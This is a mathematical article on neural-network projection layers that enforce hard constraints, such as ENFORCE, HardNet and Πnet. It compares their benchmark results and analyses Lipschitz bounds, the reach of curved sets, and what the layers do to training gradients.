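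AdaNP's output is also not quite the nearest point. The point on the curve nearest to (1, 1.2) is about (1.0787, 1.1635), roughly 0.003 from where AdaNP ends up. They differ because each step after the first finds the point nearest to the previous step's output, rather than to the original ŷ. The difference is negligible in this example, but the accuracy guarantee for convex sets no longer applies. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann warn that a step can move a prediction away from the true output even when the true output obeys the rule. During training, they therefore skip the projection whenever its first step would increase the error. They also penalise how far the projection moves a prediction, to keep the backbone's raw outputs close to the constraint set.

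Iftakher and colleagues keep ŷ in the calculation throughout. Their design, KKT-Hardnet, uses Newton's method to solve two sets of equations together:

y − ŷ + Jᵀλ = 0 and c(x, y) = 0

where λ is a list of unknown coefficients. The first equation says that the correction is perpendicular to the constraint set at y, which must be true at the nearest point. It can be true at other points as well, so for a curved set the method may return a permitted point that is not the nearest. Finding the nearest one for certain would require a global search. The method also needs the second derivatives of the constraints, which AdaNP does without.

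KKT-Hardnet and ENFORCE handle an inequality g(x, y) ≤ 0 by turning it into an equation. With s = −g and an extra variable λ for each inequality, they require

λ + s − √(λ² + s²) = 0

Squaring shows that this holds exactly when λ and s are both non-negative and at least one of them is zero. Since s cannot be negative, the output has to obey the inequality. (ENFORCE adds a small constant under the square root for numerical stability.)

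Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend HardNet to nonlinear equations and inequalities. Applying HardNet's formula repeatedly to linear approximations can fail, because the formula keeps every satisfied constraint at its current value. If the boundaries are curved, an output moving parallel to one boundary may never reach the permitted region. HardNet++ adds a damping term ε > 0:

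y′ = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

The damping lets the output drift towards or away from the boundaries of satisfied constraints. It also guarantees that the matrix has an inverse, so there can be more constraints than outputs.

Damping slows convergence. With ε = 0.3, the value in the HardNet++ experiment, two steps on y₂ = y₁² reduce the residual from 0.2 to 0.0056 and then to 0.00028, about 50 times what AdaNP leaves. Even the affine rule y₁ + y₂ = 1 takes many steps, because each step leaves 13% of the previous residual. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total squared violation shrinks by a constant factor per step under certain conditions. The damping must be strong enough for the curvature of the squared violation, and that function must have no stationary points outside the permitted set, where the process could get stuck.

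### Predicting some outputs and solving for the rest

A network can also satisfy equations without any projection. In the reactor with feeds of 10 and 8, the backbone could predict only the ethylbenzene outflow y₁, and the program could compute y₂ = 10 − y₁ and y₃ = 8 − y₁. A prediction of 6.1 would become (6.1, 3.9, 1.9), which satisfies both equations exactly. DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced in 2021, is the best-known of these predict-and-complete methods. After completing the output, it takes small steps that reduce any inequality violations while keeping the equations satisfied. Goertzen and colleagues note that it is guaranteed to converge only for linear constraints.

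How much errors are amplified depends on which outputs the backbone predicts. For the rule y₂ = 10y₁, predicting y₁ and computing y₂ amplifies errors in y₁ tenfold, as does a weighted projection with an unlimited weight on y₁. Predicting y₂ and dividing by 10 avoids this. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann bound the amplification in general by ‖J_F‖/σ, where J_F is the constraints' Jacobian with respect to the predicted outputs and σ is the smallest singular value of their Jacobian with respect to the computed ones. If the equations barely determine the computed outputs, σ is close to zero and the amplification can be very large. Nearest-point projection onto an affine set doesn't require choosing which outputs to predict, and it cannot amplify a change in the backbone's output. This advantage is smaller for curved constraints, because AdaNP's inverse (JJᵀ)⁻¹ can also become very large.

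The table below compares the designs, with m for the number of constraints and n for the number of variables, including auxiliary ones.

| Design | Constraints | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKT-hPINN | Affine equations | Exact, nearest point | Multiplication by fixed matrices |
| HardNet | Affine equations and inequalities, at most one per output | Exact, not always nearest | About m³ operations if the matrix varies with the input |
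| Πnet | Convex sets | Equations exact, inequalities and nearest point in the limit | Often 50 or more steps of about n² operations, plus n³ if the matrix varies |
| ENFORCE | Nonlinear equations and inequalities | To a tolerance, if the raw output starts close enough | About m³ operations per step |
| KKT-Hardnet | Nonlinear equations and inequalities | To a tolerance, if Newton's method converges | A larger system at each step, with second derivatives |
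| HardNet++ | Nonlinear equations and inequalities, in any number | To a tolerance, under conditions on the constraints | Many damped steps (500 in its experiment) |
| DC3 | Equations and inequalities | Linear equations exact, inequalities after enough steps | One solution of the equations, plus correction steps |

### Fitting functions

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's simplest test uses the functions y₁ = 2 sin 5x and y₂ = −sin² 5x − x², which satisfy (y₁/2)² + x² + y₂ = 0. They trained small networks on 100 points, tested them on 100,000 and repeated each run five times. The average percentage error was 0.339% for a plain network, 0.944% for one with a penalty and 0.060% for ENFORCE. ENFORCE took 8 milliseconds to process 1,000 inputs, 6 more than the plain network. Its backbone was more accurate than the plain network even when the projection was switched off after training, so the improvement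 does not come only from the final correction.

A second fitting test required the output to stay between an upper and a lower bound, with training labels that were noisy and biased outwards. The plain network broke the upper bound on 15.33% of test inputs and the lower bound on 9.33%. Adding a penalty reduced these rates to 4% and zero, and ENFORCE had no violations. However, the penalised network had a slightly lower normalised error than ENFORCE (6.86% against 7.16%), and ENFORCE took about 100 times as long to run as the plain network.

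Another test used the rule y₁² = y₂³, whose curve has a sharp point at the origin. The convergence theorem does not apply there because J is zero. All 100,000 test outputs still met the rule to within 10⁻⁶, including those near the sharp point.

### Solving optimisation problems

In most of the larger benchmarks, a network learns to replace a numerical solver. The network receives the numbers that define one optimisation problem and returns values for its variables. The problem's objective serves as the loss, so training requires no solved examples. A good network comes close to the solver's objective value, satisfies the constraints and runs much faster than the solver.

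In one such test, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann used 833 nonconvex problems, each with 200 variables and 150 linear equations. The results were as follows, with lower objective values being better:

| Method | Average objective | Time for all 833 problems (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IPOPT, a standard solver | −10.64 | 0.379 |
| ENFORCE | −10.59 | 0.016 |
| DC3 | −6.27 | 0.004 |

The solver's time is what it would take with a separate processor for every problem. All three methods satisfied the equations. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann attribute ENFORCE's advantage over DC3 to the stability of projection. That is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of stability from the effects of other differences between the methods.

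They then replaced the linear equations with 150 quadratic ones. ENFORCE's objective was about 6% worse than IPOPT's (−27.77 against −29.45), and it took 0.14 seconds against 3.40. They did not run DC3 on these problems, because its published code would have needed substantial changes. Smaller problems with 100 variables gave mixed results:

| Quadratic constraints | IPOPT | ENFORCE | ENFORCE's shortfall |
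|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −26.27 | −26.37 | none |
| 30 | −21.81 | −21.48 | 1.5% |
| 50 | −18.05 | −16.68 | 7.6% |
| 70 | −11.69 | −7.75 | 34% |

ENFORCE could beat IPOPT in the first row because IPOPT finds a local minimum, which may not be the best one. With 70 constraints, ENFORCE still satisfied all of them, but its objective value was a third worse, so the 6% figure isn't necessarily typical.

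Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on similar problems with inequalities added, the largest with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. Πnet solved the vast majority, where a problem counted as solved if the largest violation was at most 10⁻³ and the objective was within 5% of the solver's. On the large problems, DC3 diverged during training until they cut the step size of its corrections to 10⁻⁸, and even then its violations and objective values were too poor to be useful. For a batch of 1,024 large nonconvex problems, DC3 took 0.025 seconds, Πnet 0.28 seconds and IPOPT about three hours. A version of Πnet that used JAXopt, a general-purpose optimisation library, for the projection took 19 seconds.

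Conventional solvers are still faster on some easy problems. On a single small convex problem, a solver set up to reuse its earlier calculations took 0.0006 seconds, while Πnet took 0.0055 seconds.

Grontas and colleagues also tested whether the projection has to be present during training. On the smaller nonconvex problems, after about 8 seconds of training, a network with the projection layer added only afterwards was 2.2% worse than the solver on average, while a network trained with the layer was 0.2% worse. Training for 50 seconds reduced the gap to 0.07% for the network trained with the layer, but longer training did not help the one trained without it.

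HardNet++ has one experiment, on steering a simulated wheeled robot around an obstacle. Each plan covers ten time steps and has 50 variables, 30 equations of motion and 50 inequalities. Goertzen and colleagues tested 100 starting positions:

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost over the solver | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest violation, equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
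| Largest violation, control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation, obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced plans with much lower objective values and violated the inequality constraints least. Unlike DC3, however, it did not satisfy the equations of motion exactly, even after 500 steps. Its theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small violation after enough steps, which is weaker than the exact guarantee of a closed-form layer.

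### Modelling chemical plants

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann compared ENFORCE with KKT-Hardnet, and with a faster rewrite called KKT-Hardnet-v2, on two engineering problems. In the first, networks predict the behaviour of a distillation process that separates a refrigerant mixture. The second is a pooling problem, in which a plant blends three feeds into two products with limits on sulphur content.

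| Method | Distillation: mean squared error | Distillation: training time (seconds) | Pooling: mean squared error | Pooling: largest violation of the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 105 | 64 | 7.4 |
| KKT-Hardnet | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 38,631 | 54 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| KKT-Hardnet-v2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 415 | 48 | 0.003 |
| ENFORCE | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 391 | 61 | below 10⁻⁷ |

The plain network was the most accurate on distillation, although it violated the equations by up to 0.003. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann say ENFORCE had the lowest error, but that is true only among the constrained networks. They also conclude that ENFORCE trains up to 1,000 times faster than KKT-Hardnet, but their figures show it training about 100 times faster, and barely faster than the rewrite.

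On the pooling problem, both versions of KKT-Hardnet were more accurate than ENFORCE. The rewritten version had the lowest average error, but its results varied widely and it did not always satisfy the constraints. ENFORCE was the fastest of the three constrained networks to run, taking 0.057 seconds, compared with 0.18 for the rewritten version and 0.66 for the original.

The experiments on ENFORCE, Πnet and HardNet++ measure accuracy or objective value, constraint violations and speed, but include no adversarial tests. The closest is ENFORCE's fitting test with biased labels, which corrupts the training data but not the test inputs.

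## When can a projection layer amplify a change?

The 1-Lipschitz proof applies when the layer moves two raw outputs to the nearest points of the same convex set. A curved set such as a circle is not convex, and projecting onto it can push outputs apart. If the constraint depends on the network's input, changing the input also moves the constraint set, and the final output can then change by more than the raw output did, even when the sets are flat.

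### Projecting onto a circle

Suppose a network predicts a compass heading as two coordinates, which must satisfy y₁² + y₂² = 1. The first tutorial in the ENFORCE software package, by Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, uses this unit circle as its constraint. The nearest point of the circle lies in the same direction from the centre as the raw output, so

P(ŷ) = ŷ / ‖ŷ‖

Let ρ be the raw output's distance from the centre. The projection removes a small change towards or away from the centre and multiplies a small sideways change by 1/ρ, so it shrinks sideways changes outside the circle and amplifies them inside it. For example, the raw outputs (0.5, 0.05) and (0.5, −0.05) are 0.1 apart, but their projections, (0.995, 0.0995) and (0.995, −0.0995), are about 0.199 apart.

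The factor grows without limit near the centre of the circle. The layer maps the raw output (0.001, 0) to (1, 0) and (−0.001, 0) to (−1, 0), so a gap of 0.002 becomes a gap of 2. The centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Whichever point the layer maps it to, some raw outputs arbitrarily close to the centre map to the opposite side, so the projection is discontinuous there and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

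Projection onto the circle stretches distances only inside it. For a raw output outside the circle, the nearest point on the circle is also the nearest point in the solid disc. The disc is convex, so the 1-Lipschitz proof covers any two such outputs. The direction of curvature also matters for accuracy. *Nonlinear Reconciliation* (Nespoli, 2026) proves one theorem on when projection reduces error for surfaces whose curvature keeps the same sign, and a separate one for surfaces whose curvature changes sign.

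### Reach

For other curved sets, the circle's radius is replaced by the reach τ, the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to the set has exactly one nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. The curve y₂ = y₁² has a reach of ½ because it bends most sharply at the origin, where it matches a circle of radius ½. At (0, 0.4), which is just within the reach, the projection stretches small sideways changes by a factor of 5. The point (0, 1) is beyond the reach and has two nearest points, (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5).

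Gaps in the constraint set can also limit its reach. If an output describes a valve that must be fully closed (0) or fully open (1), the constraint set is a pair of points with a reach of ½. Projection then rounds the output, sending 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1.

The curve y₁² = y₂³ has a reach of zero because raw outputs arbitrarily close to its sharp point at the origin can have two nearest points, one on each branch. ENFORCE and KKT-Hardnet turn inequalities into equations with a method that also produces a set with zero reach. The set contains the non-negative pairs (s, λ) in which at least one value is zero, and it forms an L shape. The nearest permitted pair to (0.11, 0.10) is (0.11, 0), and the nearest to (0.10, 0.11) is (0, 0.11), so projection increases the distance between the pairs from 0.014 to 0.156. Even a simple convex constraint such as y ≥ 0 becomes nonconvex in this form.

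Herbert Federer introduced reach in his 1959 paper *Curvature Measures* and proved a bound on the stretching. If u and v are both within a distance r of the set, and r is less than τ, then

‖P(u) − P(v)‖ ≤ τ/(τ − r) · ‖u − v‖

The proof follows the one for convex sets, with one change. Let p be the nearest point to u, and let n be the unit vector pointing from p towards u. Federer showed that if u moves directly away from p, then p remains its nearest point until the distance reaches τ. So no other point q of the set can be closer than τ to the point p + τn:

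‖p + τn − q‖² ≥ τ²

Expanding the square gives 2τ⟨n, q − p⟩ ≤ ‖q − p‖². Since u − p is n multiplied by a length of at most r,

⟨u − p, q − p⟩ ≤ (r/2τ) ‖q − p‖²

For a convex set, the right-hand side was zero. Now let q be the nearest point to v. The same inequality holds with the two pairs exchanged, and adding them gives

(1 − r/τ) ‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨u − v, p − q⟩ ≤ ‖u − v‖ ‖p − q‖

Dividing by (1 − r/τ)‖p − q‖ gives Federer's bound.

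If the raw outputs are no farther from the set than a tenth of its reach, the projection can stretch distances by at most 11%. At half the reach the limit is a factor of 2, and at nine tenths it is a factor of 10. This bound cannot be improved in general. Inside the unit circle, r = 1 − ρ and the bound equals 1/ρ, which is exactly how much the projection stretches small sideways changes. For the valve, r = 0.499 gives a factor of 500, which is how much rounding stretches the gap between 0.499 and 0.501. The bound can be too loose, though, because it doesn't account for which side of the set the raw output is on. Outside the circle it is still above 1, although the projection stretches nothing there.

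A convex set has infinite reach because every point has a unique nearest point in the set. Lucas Bunt and Theodore Motzkin proved in the 1930s that no other closed sets in finite-dimensional Euclidean space have this property. Their result also follows from Federer's bound. If every point has a unique nearest point, the bound holds for every τ, so the factor τ/(τ − r) can be made arbitrarily close to 1. The projection is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and by Phelps's converse the set is convex.

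Exact projection onto a closed nonconvex set never has a finite Lipschitz constant over all raw outputs. Because the set is nonconvex, some raw output u must have two nearest points, p and q. Moving u slightly towards p makes p its only nearest point, and moving it slightly towards q does the same for q. Two raw outputs can therefore be arbitrarily close while the layer maps them to points ‖p − q‖ apart.

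A bound for a curved constraint therefore requires a guarantee that the backbone's raw outputs stay close to the set. ENFORCE's training penalty lowers the average projection displacement on the training data, which should make severe stretching rarer. But it doesn't guarantee a maximum displacement for other inputs, which Federer's bound requires. The designer also has to know the set's reach, which depends on its whole shape and may be hard to compute for a large system of equations.

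### Projecting in linearised steps

Federer's bound doesn't apply directly to ENFORCE's projection module, AdaNP, which projects onto flat approximations of the curved set. For the unit circle, the residual is ‖y‖² − 1 and its Jacobian is 2yᵀ. One step is

y ↦ y − 2y(‖y‖² − 1)/(4‖y‖²) = (y/2)(1 + 1/‖y‖²)

The step keeps the direction of y and changes its length from ρ to (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. It multiplies small sideways changes by (1 + 1/ρ²)/2, which is 2.5 at ρ = 0.5, compared with 2 for the exact projection. It also stretches changes towards or away from the centre, which the exact projection would remove. Further steps bring the module closer to the exact projection. Starting from ρ = 0.5, the figures are:

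| Steps | Length of output | Sideways changes multiplied by | Changes in length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.025 | 2.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.0003 | 2.0006 | 0.007 |
| Exact projection | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first row matters because training may use only one step. In the fitting test with y₁ = 2 sin 5x, loosening the training tolerance from 10⁻⁵ to 1 reduced the average depth of AdaNP from about three steps to one. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann found that this had little effect on accuracy, and they recommend loose tolerances during training.

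Closer to the centre, a single step is much worse than the exact projection. At ρ = 0.1, it multiplies sideways changes by 50.5, compared with 10 for the exact projection, and produces an output of length 5.05. At the centre, the Jacobian is zero, so the step is undefined.

The extra stretching comes from the residual. Differentiating the general step y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹c gives

I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J − (derivative of Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹) · c

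The first two terms are the matrix Π for the flat approximation, which cannot amplify a change. The last term is proportional to the residual c, and it vanishes if J does not change with y. A step is therefore close to 1-Lipschitz for small changes if it starts close to the constraint set or if the constraint is nearly flat.

AdaNP can also amplify a change less than the exact projection does. The raw outputs (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) are 0.02 apart, but their nearest points on the curve y₂ = y₁² are about 1.41 apart, on opposite arms. AdaNP sends them to roughly (0.03, 0.0009) and (−0.03, 0.0009), which are 0.06 apart. This stretches the gap by a factor of 3 and avoids the large jump, but it moves each raw output by about 1.0, while the nearest permitted point is about 0.86 away.

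Its adaptive depth causes tiny jumps of its own, because two almost identical raw outputs can receive different numbers of steps. On the unit circle with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the extra step moves the output by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Such a jump is harmless in most applications, but it makes the map discontinuous, so a proof that relies on a Lipschitz constant would have to account for it separately.

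### How ENFORCE's claim changed

In the abstract of the May 2025 version of the ENFORCE paper, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann say they prove that their projection mapping is 1-Lipschitz. They do not limit the claim to any type of constraint, although the paper is about nonlinear constraints. The circle is a counterexample to the general claim, for both exact projection and a single linearised step.

A later revision limits the proof to affine constraint sets, in both the abstract and the proposition. It adds that for nonlinear constraints "global non-expansiveness does not generally hold". According to an appendix, a point far from a curved set may not have a unique nearest point in the set, but conditions such as positive reach ensure uniqueness close to the set. The revision cites an article from a January 2026 journal issue, so it probably dates from late 2025 at the earliest.

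A linearised step can amplify a change when the constraint is curved. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann write the step as B\*ŷ + v\*, where B\* is an orthogonal projection matrix and so never lengthens a vector. If B\* and v\* were constant, the step would be 1-Lipschitz. For a curved constraint, both depend on ŷ, so the difference between two outputs includes terms besides B\* times the difference between the raw outputs. On the circle at ρ = 0.5, B\* has a largest singular value of 1, but the step stretches sideways changes by a factor of 2.5.

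The revised proposition is correct, but it is limited to constraints of the form c(y) = 0, which do not depend on the network's input x. In the same paper's linear optimisation benchmark, the constraint is Cy = x, where C is a fixed matrix, so it changes with x. There, the proposition applies to any two raw outputs for the same x, but it does not compare the outputs for two different values of x, which is the comparison that matters when someone perturbs the input.

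### When the input moves a flat set

Take the constraint Ax + By = b, and write B⁺ for the pseudoinverse Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹. The network's final output is

y(x) = Πf(x) + B⁺(b − Ax)

If the input changes by δ, the output changes by

Π(f(x + δ) − f(x)) − B⁺Aδ

The first term lies along the flat set. The second is perpendicular to it and shifts the output from the old set to the new one. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the whole change is the sum of the two squared lengths. If the backbone has Lipschitz constant L_f, the first term has length at most L_f‖δ‖, so

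Lip(y) ≤ √(L_f² + ‖B⁺A‖²)

where ‖B⁺A‖ is the matrix's largest singular value. The earlier inequality, Lip(P∘f) ≤ Lip(f), is the special case A = 0.

The same calculation shows that Lip(y) is at least ‖B⁺A‖, because the perpendicular term is present whatever the backbone does. This lower bound applies to any method that enforces the constraint, not only projection. Satisfying the constraint at both inputs requires changing the output by some Δy with BΔy = −Aδ, and the shortest such change is −B⁺Aδ.

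In the reactor, extra benzene in the feed changes both balance equations, and extra ethylene changes one. With the backbone's raw output held constant, the layer responds as follows:

| Change in feed | Change in (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Length of change in feed | Length of change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more benzene | (0.33, 0.67, −0.33) | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1 more ethylene | (0.33, −0.33, 0.67) | 1 | 0.82 |
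| 1 more benzene, 1 less ethylene | (0, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The last row shows the worst direction, so ‖B⁺A‖ = 1. Adding the projection layer to a backbone with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could therefore produce a network with a constant of √2. Even a backbone that predicted (6, 4, 2) for every input would produce a network with a constant of 1. For a backbone with a constant in the thousands, the extra term makes almost no difference.

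The extra term is larger if two equations nearly repeat each other. Suppose two streams carry 1 and 1.01 units of heat per unit of flow, and the network must split a total flow x₁ between them so that the total heat is x₂:

y₁ + y₂ = x₁

y₁ + 1.01y₂ = x₂

With x₁ = 1, the only solution is (1, 0) when x₂ = 1 and (0, 1) when x₂ = 1.01. A 1% change in one input therefore moves the entire flow from one stream to the other. The largest singular value of the matrix B⁺A is about 200, and no training could reduce the network's sensitivity below that.

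ENFORCE's linear benchmark uses the constraint Cy = x, with 150 equations, 200 outputs and a randomly generated C. For this constraint, ‖B⁺A‖ is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of C. If C's entries are independent standard normal numbers, ‖B⁺A‖ is about 0.5, so the moving constraint adds little. With more equations for the same number of outputs, C's smallest singular value would typically be lower and ‖B⁺A‖ higher.

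If the right-hand side is a nonlinear function of the input, By = g(x), the bound holds with the Lipschitz constant of B⁺g in place of ‖B⁺A‖. That constant can vary greatly with the range of inputs. In the paper's nonlinear benchmark, the left-hand side is quadratic in y, the right-hand side is x³, and x runs from −5 to 5. The right-hand side changes 75 times as fast as x at the ends of that range and hardly changes near zero.

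### When the input changes the coefficients

If B depends on the input, there may be no finite bound on the amplification. The constraint x·y₁ = 1 is affine in y₁ for any given x, but it forces y₁ to equal 1/x, whatever the backbone outputs. Moving x from 0.1 to 0.09 moves y₁ from 10 to about 11.1, which is 111 times the change in x. This factor grows without limit as x approaches zero.

The pooling problem from the ENFORCE experiments contains a rule of the same kind. The network receives flow rates and predicts, among other things, the sulphur fraction in a mixing tank. Because sulphur is conserved, this fraction times the total flow must equal the amount of sulphur entering. Suppose one feed contains 3% sulphur and the other 1%. With 10 units of each, the mixture contains 2% sulphur, and an extra 0.01 units of the first feed raises the sulphur content by 0.0005 percentage points. With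 0.1 units of each, the same extra 0.01 units raises it by 0.048 percentage points, almost 100 times as much.

The size of the raw output can also affect the amplification. Suppose a valve setting x fixes the ratio of two outgoing streams, y₂ = x·y₁, so that changing x rotates the constraint set about the origin. If the raw output is (100, 0), moving x from 0 to 0.01 moves the projected output from (100, 0) to about (99.99, 1.00), a change about 100 times as large as the change in x. With a raw output of (1, 0), the factor would be about 1. A Lipschitz bound for such a layer therefore requires limits on both the size of the backbone's output and the backbone's Lipschitz constant.

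For small changes, one formula gives the unavoidable sensitivity in all of these examples. Suppose a differentiable network satisfies c(x, y(x)) = 0 for every input x, and let J_x and J_y be the constraint's Jacobians with respect to x and y. Differentiating the constraint gives

J_y · (dy/dx) = −J_x

If the rows of J_y are linearly independent, the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian must be at least ‖J_y⁺J_x‖. For x·y₁ = 1, J_y is x and J_x is y₁ = 1/x, so this lower bound is 1/x². For the constraint (y₁/2)² + x² + y₂ = 0 from ENFORCE's fitting test, it is 2|x|/√(1 + y₁²/4), which is at most 4 for x between −2 and 2. The function the network has to learn is more sensitive than this, since 2 sin 5x has a slope of up to 10.

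A true system that obeys the constraint is at least this sensitive, so a network that matched the system perfectly would be too. But if x is a faulty or tampered reading, the layer enforces the constraint for the wrong x, which can cause a large output error even if the backbone ignores that reading.

### When the input moves a convex set

Inequality constraints can depend on the input as well. *HardNet* describes its method as the first with an efficient forward pass to enforce more than one input-dependent inequality. For such constraints, the effect of moving the set separates from the effect of moving the raw output. Suppose an input change moves the raw output from u to v and the constraint set from C to D. By the triangle inequality,

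‖P_D(v) − P_C(u)‖ ≤ ‖v − u‖ + ‖P_D(u) − P_C(u)‖

The first term on the right comes from the fact that projection onto the convex set D is 1-Lipschitz. The second is the distance between two projections of the same raw output, one onto the old set and one onto the new set. How fast this distance can grow depends on how the set moves.

If the set C shifts by a vector s, the nearest point moves by at most ‖s‖. Projection is firmly nonexpansive, so the correction u − P(u) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the raw output u. Shifting C by s changes the correction exactly as shifting u by −s would, so the correction changes by at most ‖s‖. Since u itself stays fixed, the final output changes by the same amount as the correction.

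There is also a Lipschitz bound for sets with flat sides, Gy ≤ g(x), provided the matrix G is fixed. At any raw output, the projection acts as if some of the inequalities were equations and the others were absent. If G_I contains the rows for the active inequalities, the projection is

ŷ − G_I⁺(G_Iŷ − g_I(x))

where the active rows can always be chosen to be linearly independent. There are finitely many such choices, so ‖G_I⁺‖ has a largest value M. The argument for equations then gives a bound of √(L_f² + M²L_g²), where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. For separate capacity limits, such as y₁ ≤ g₁ and y₂ ≤ g₂, M is 1. It can be much larger if two sides of the set are nearly parallel.

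A projection layer can greatly amplify small changes when the permitted set has a curved boundary. Consider the rule y² ≤ x, which allows y to lie between −√x and √x. If the raw output is 5, the layer returns √x. Moving x from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, which is 100 times as far, and the factor is even larger for smaller changes. At x = 0, the permitted interval is a single point. The function √x is Hölder continuous with exponent ½, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the square root of the change in its input. Reducing the input change by a factor of 100 may then reduce the output change by only a factor of 10.

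Stephen Robinson's work on sensitivity in optimisation, from around 1980, gives a condition that rules this out. If the constraints are smooth, convex in y, and vary smoothly with x, the projection is Lipschitz near any input where the gradients of the active constraints with respect to y are linearly independent. The constraint y² ≤ x fails this condition at x = 0, where it is active and its gradient, 2y, is zero.

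Without such conditions, there is still a bound based on how far apart the two sets are. The Hausdorff distance η between C and D is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Let p and q be the points of C and D nearest to the same raw output u. Some point q′ of C lies within η of q. The angle condition for C gives ⟨u − p, q′ − p⟩ ≤ 0, and replacing q′ by q adds at most η‖u − p‖:

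⟨u − p, q − p⟩ ≤ η‖u − p‖

The same argument for D gives ⟨u − q, p − q⟩ ≤ η‖u − q‖. The left-hand sides add up to ‖p − q‖², so

‖p − q‖ ≤ √(η(‖u − p‖ + ‖u − q‖))

This is a Hölder bound with exponent ½. The two lengths in the brackets are the projection displacements, so the bound is tighter when the raw output is close to both sets. If the sets are 0.0001 apart and both displacements are 1, the projected outputs may be up to 0.014 apart. If both displacements are 0.01, the bound falls to 0.0014.

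The square root in the bound is necessary. For example, the set of points with y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is at Hausdorff distance t² from the slightly larger set in which y₂ can be as high as the smaller of t·y₁ and t². The nearest point to (0, 1) is (0, 0) in the first set and (t, t²)/(1 + t²) in the second. These two points are about t apart when t is small. With t = 0.01, the sets differ by 0.0001, but the projected output moves by about 0.01.

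If the constraint set changes abruptly, even a Hölder bound is impossible. *HardNet*'s applications include piecewise constraints, which switch from one formula to another as the input varies. Suppose a rule requires y ≤ 1 when x is below a threshold and y ≥ 2 otherwise. Any network that satisfies the rule must jump by at least 1 at the threshold, however smooth its backbone is.

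## What does a projection layer do to the training gradients?

Training adjusts the backbone's weights using the gradient of the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient by starting with the gradient at the network's output and working back towards the input, multiplying by each layer's transposed Jacobian. The projection layer comes last, so every gradient passes through it before reaching the backbone.

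### Multiplying by Π

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected output. For an affine constraint, the layer's Jacobian is the matrix Π for every raw output. Π is symmetric, so the backbone receives

gradient at the raw output = Πᵀg = Πg

The projection Π never lengthens a vector, so ‖Πg‖ ≤ ‖g‖, as Lastrucci and Schweidtmann show in an appendix. The bound holds even if the constraint depends on the network's input, because the input stays fixed during differentiation with respect to the weights.

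Predict-and-complete methods have no such bound. For the rule y₂ = 10y₁, if the backbone predicts only y₁ and g is (0.1, 1), the backbone receives a gradient of 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 10.1. A projection layer would pass back (0.1, 1) unchanged, with a length of about 1.

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann say that the 1-Lipschitz property ensures "stable gradient propagation", but it does so only through the projection layer. In a backbone of ten layers, a gradient passes back through nine of them to reach the first. If each one doubles it, it grows 512 times, and if each one halves it, it shrinks by the same factor. (Shrinkage can be a problem even in networks built entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers.)

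The layer also changes where the program evaluates the loss, so the backbone's gradient can be larger than it would be without the layer, even when the layer shortens g. Suppose the loss is y₁⁴, the rule is y₁ + y₂ = 2 and the raw output is (0, 0). Without the layer, the gradient would be zero. With it, the output is (1, 1), g is (4, 0) and the backbone receives (2, −2).

### The missing component

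If the loss in the reactor example is half the squared error, g is the projected output minus the true one. The raw output (6.1, 4.2, 1.9) projects to (6, 4, 2), and the true outflow is (7, 3, 1), so g is (−1, 1, 1). This gradient is parallel to the constraint set, so the layer passes all of it to the backbone. A plain network with the same raw output would receive (−0.9, 1.2, 0.9). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (0.1, 0.2, −0.1), which is the displacement that the projection removes.

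Training on the projected output therefore does not correct the displacement. The raw output (106, 204, −98) also projects to (6, 4, 2), so it has the same loss and gradient. That gradient moves the raw output neither toward the constraint set nor away from it. But all inputs share the same weights, so an update that improves the prediction for one input can shift the raw output for another in any direction, and the backbone's outputs can drift far from the set.

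For an affine constraint, drift does little harm to the final output because the layer removes any displacement. Very large displacements do cause rounding errors. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, a displacement of a million causes an error of a few hundredths. Drift matters more for methods that project in repeated steps, because they may need more steps, and for curved constraints, because linear approximations get worse with distance.

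Losing the perpendicular component of the gradient can even help when measurement errors make the training labels violate a mass balance, because that component would train the backbone to reproduce the violation.

### Outputs that receive no gradient

With equations, the deleted directions lead only to forbidden outputs. With inequalities, they can also lead to better permitted ones. Suppose two outputs must each lie between 0 and 1, and the true values are (0.6, 0.3). The raw output (1.5, −0.2) projects to the corner (1, 0), so g is (0.4, −0.3). A small change to either raw value leaves the projected output at the corner. The layer's Jacobian there is zero, and the backbone receives no gradient from this example, although its prediction is wrong by 0.5. (An attacker who relies on gradients would also get zero here.)

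*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) calls this problem gradient saturation. For a set with flat sides, each independent active constraint removes one direction from the gradient. An output that breaks one limit out of a hundred therefore loses little of its gradient, but the gradient vanishes entirely if the output projects to a corner.

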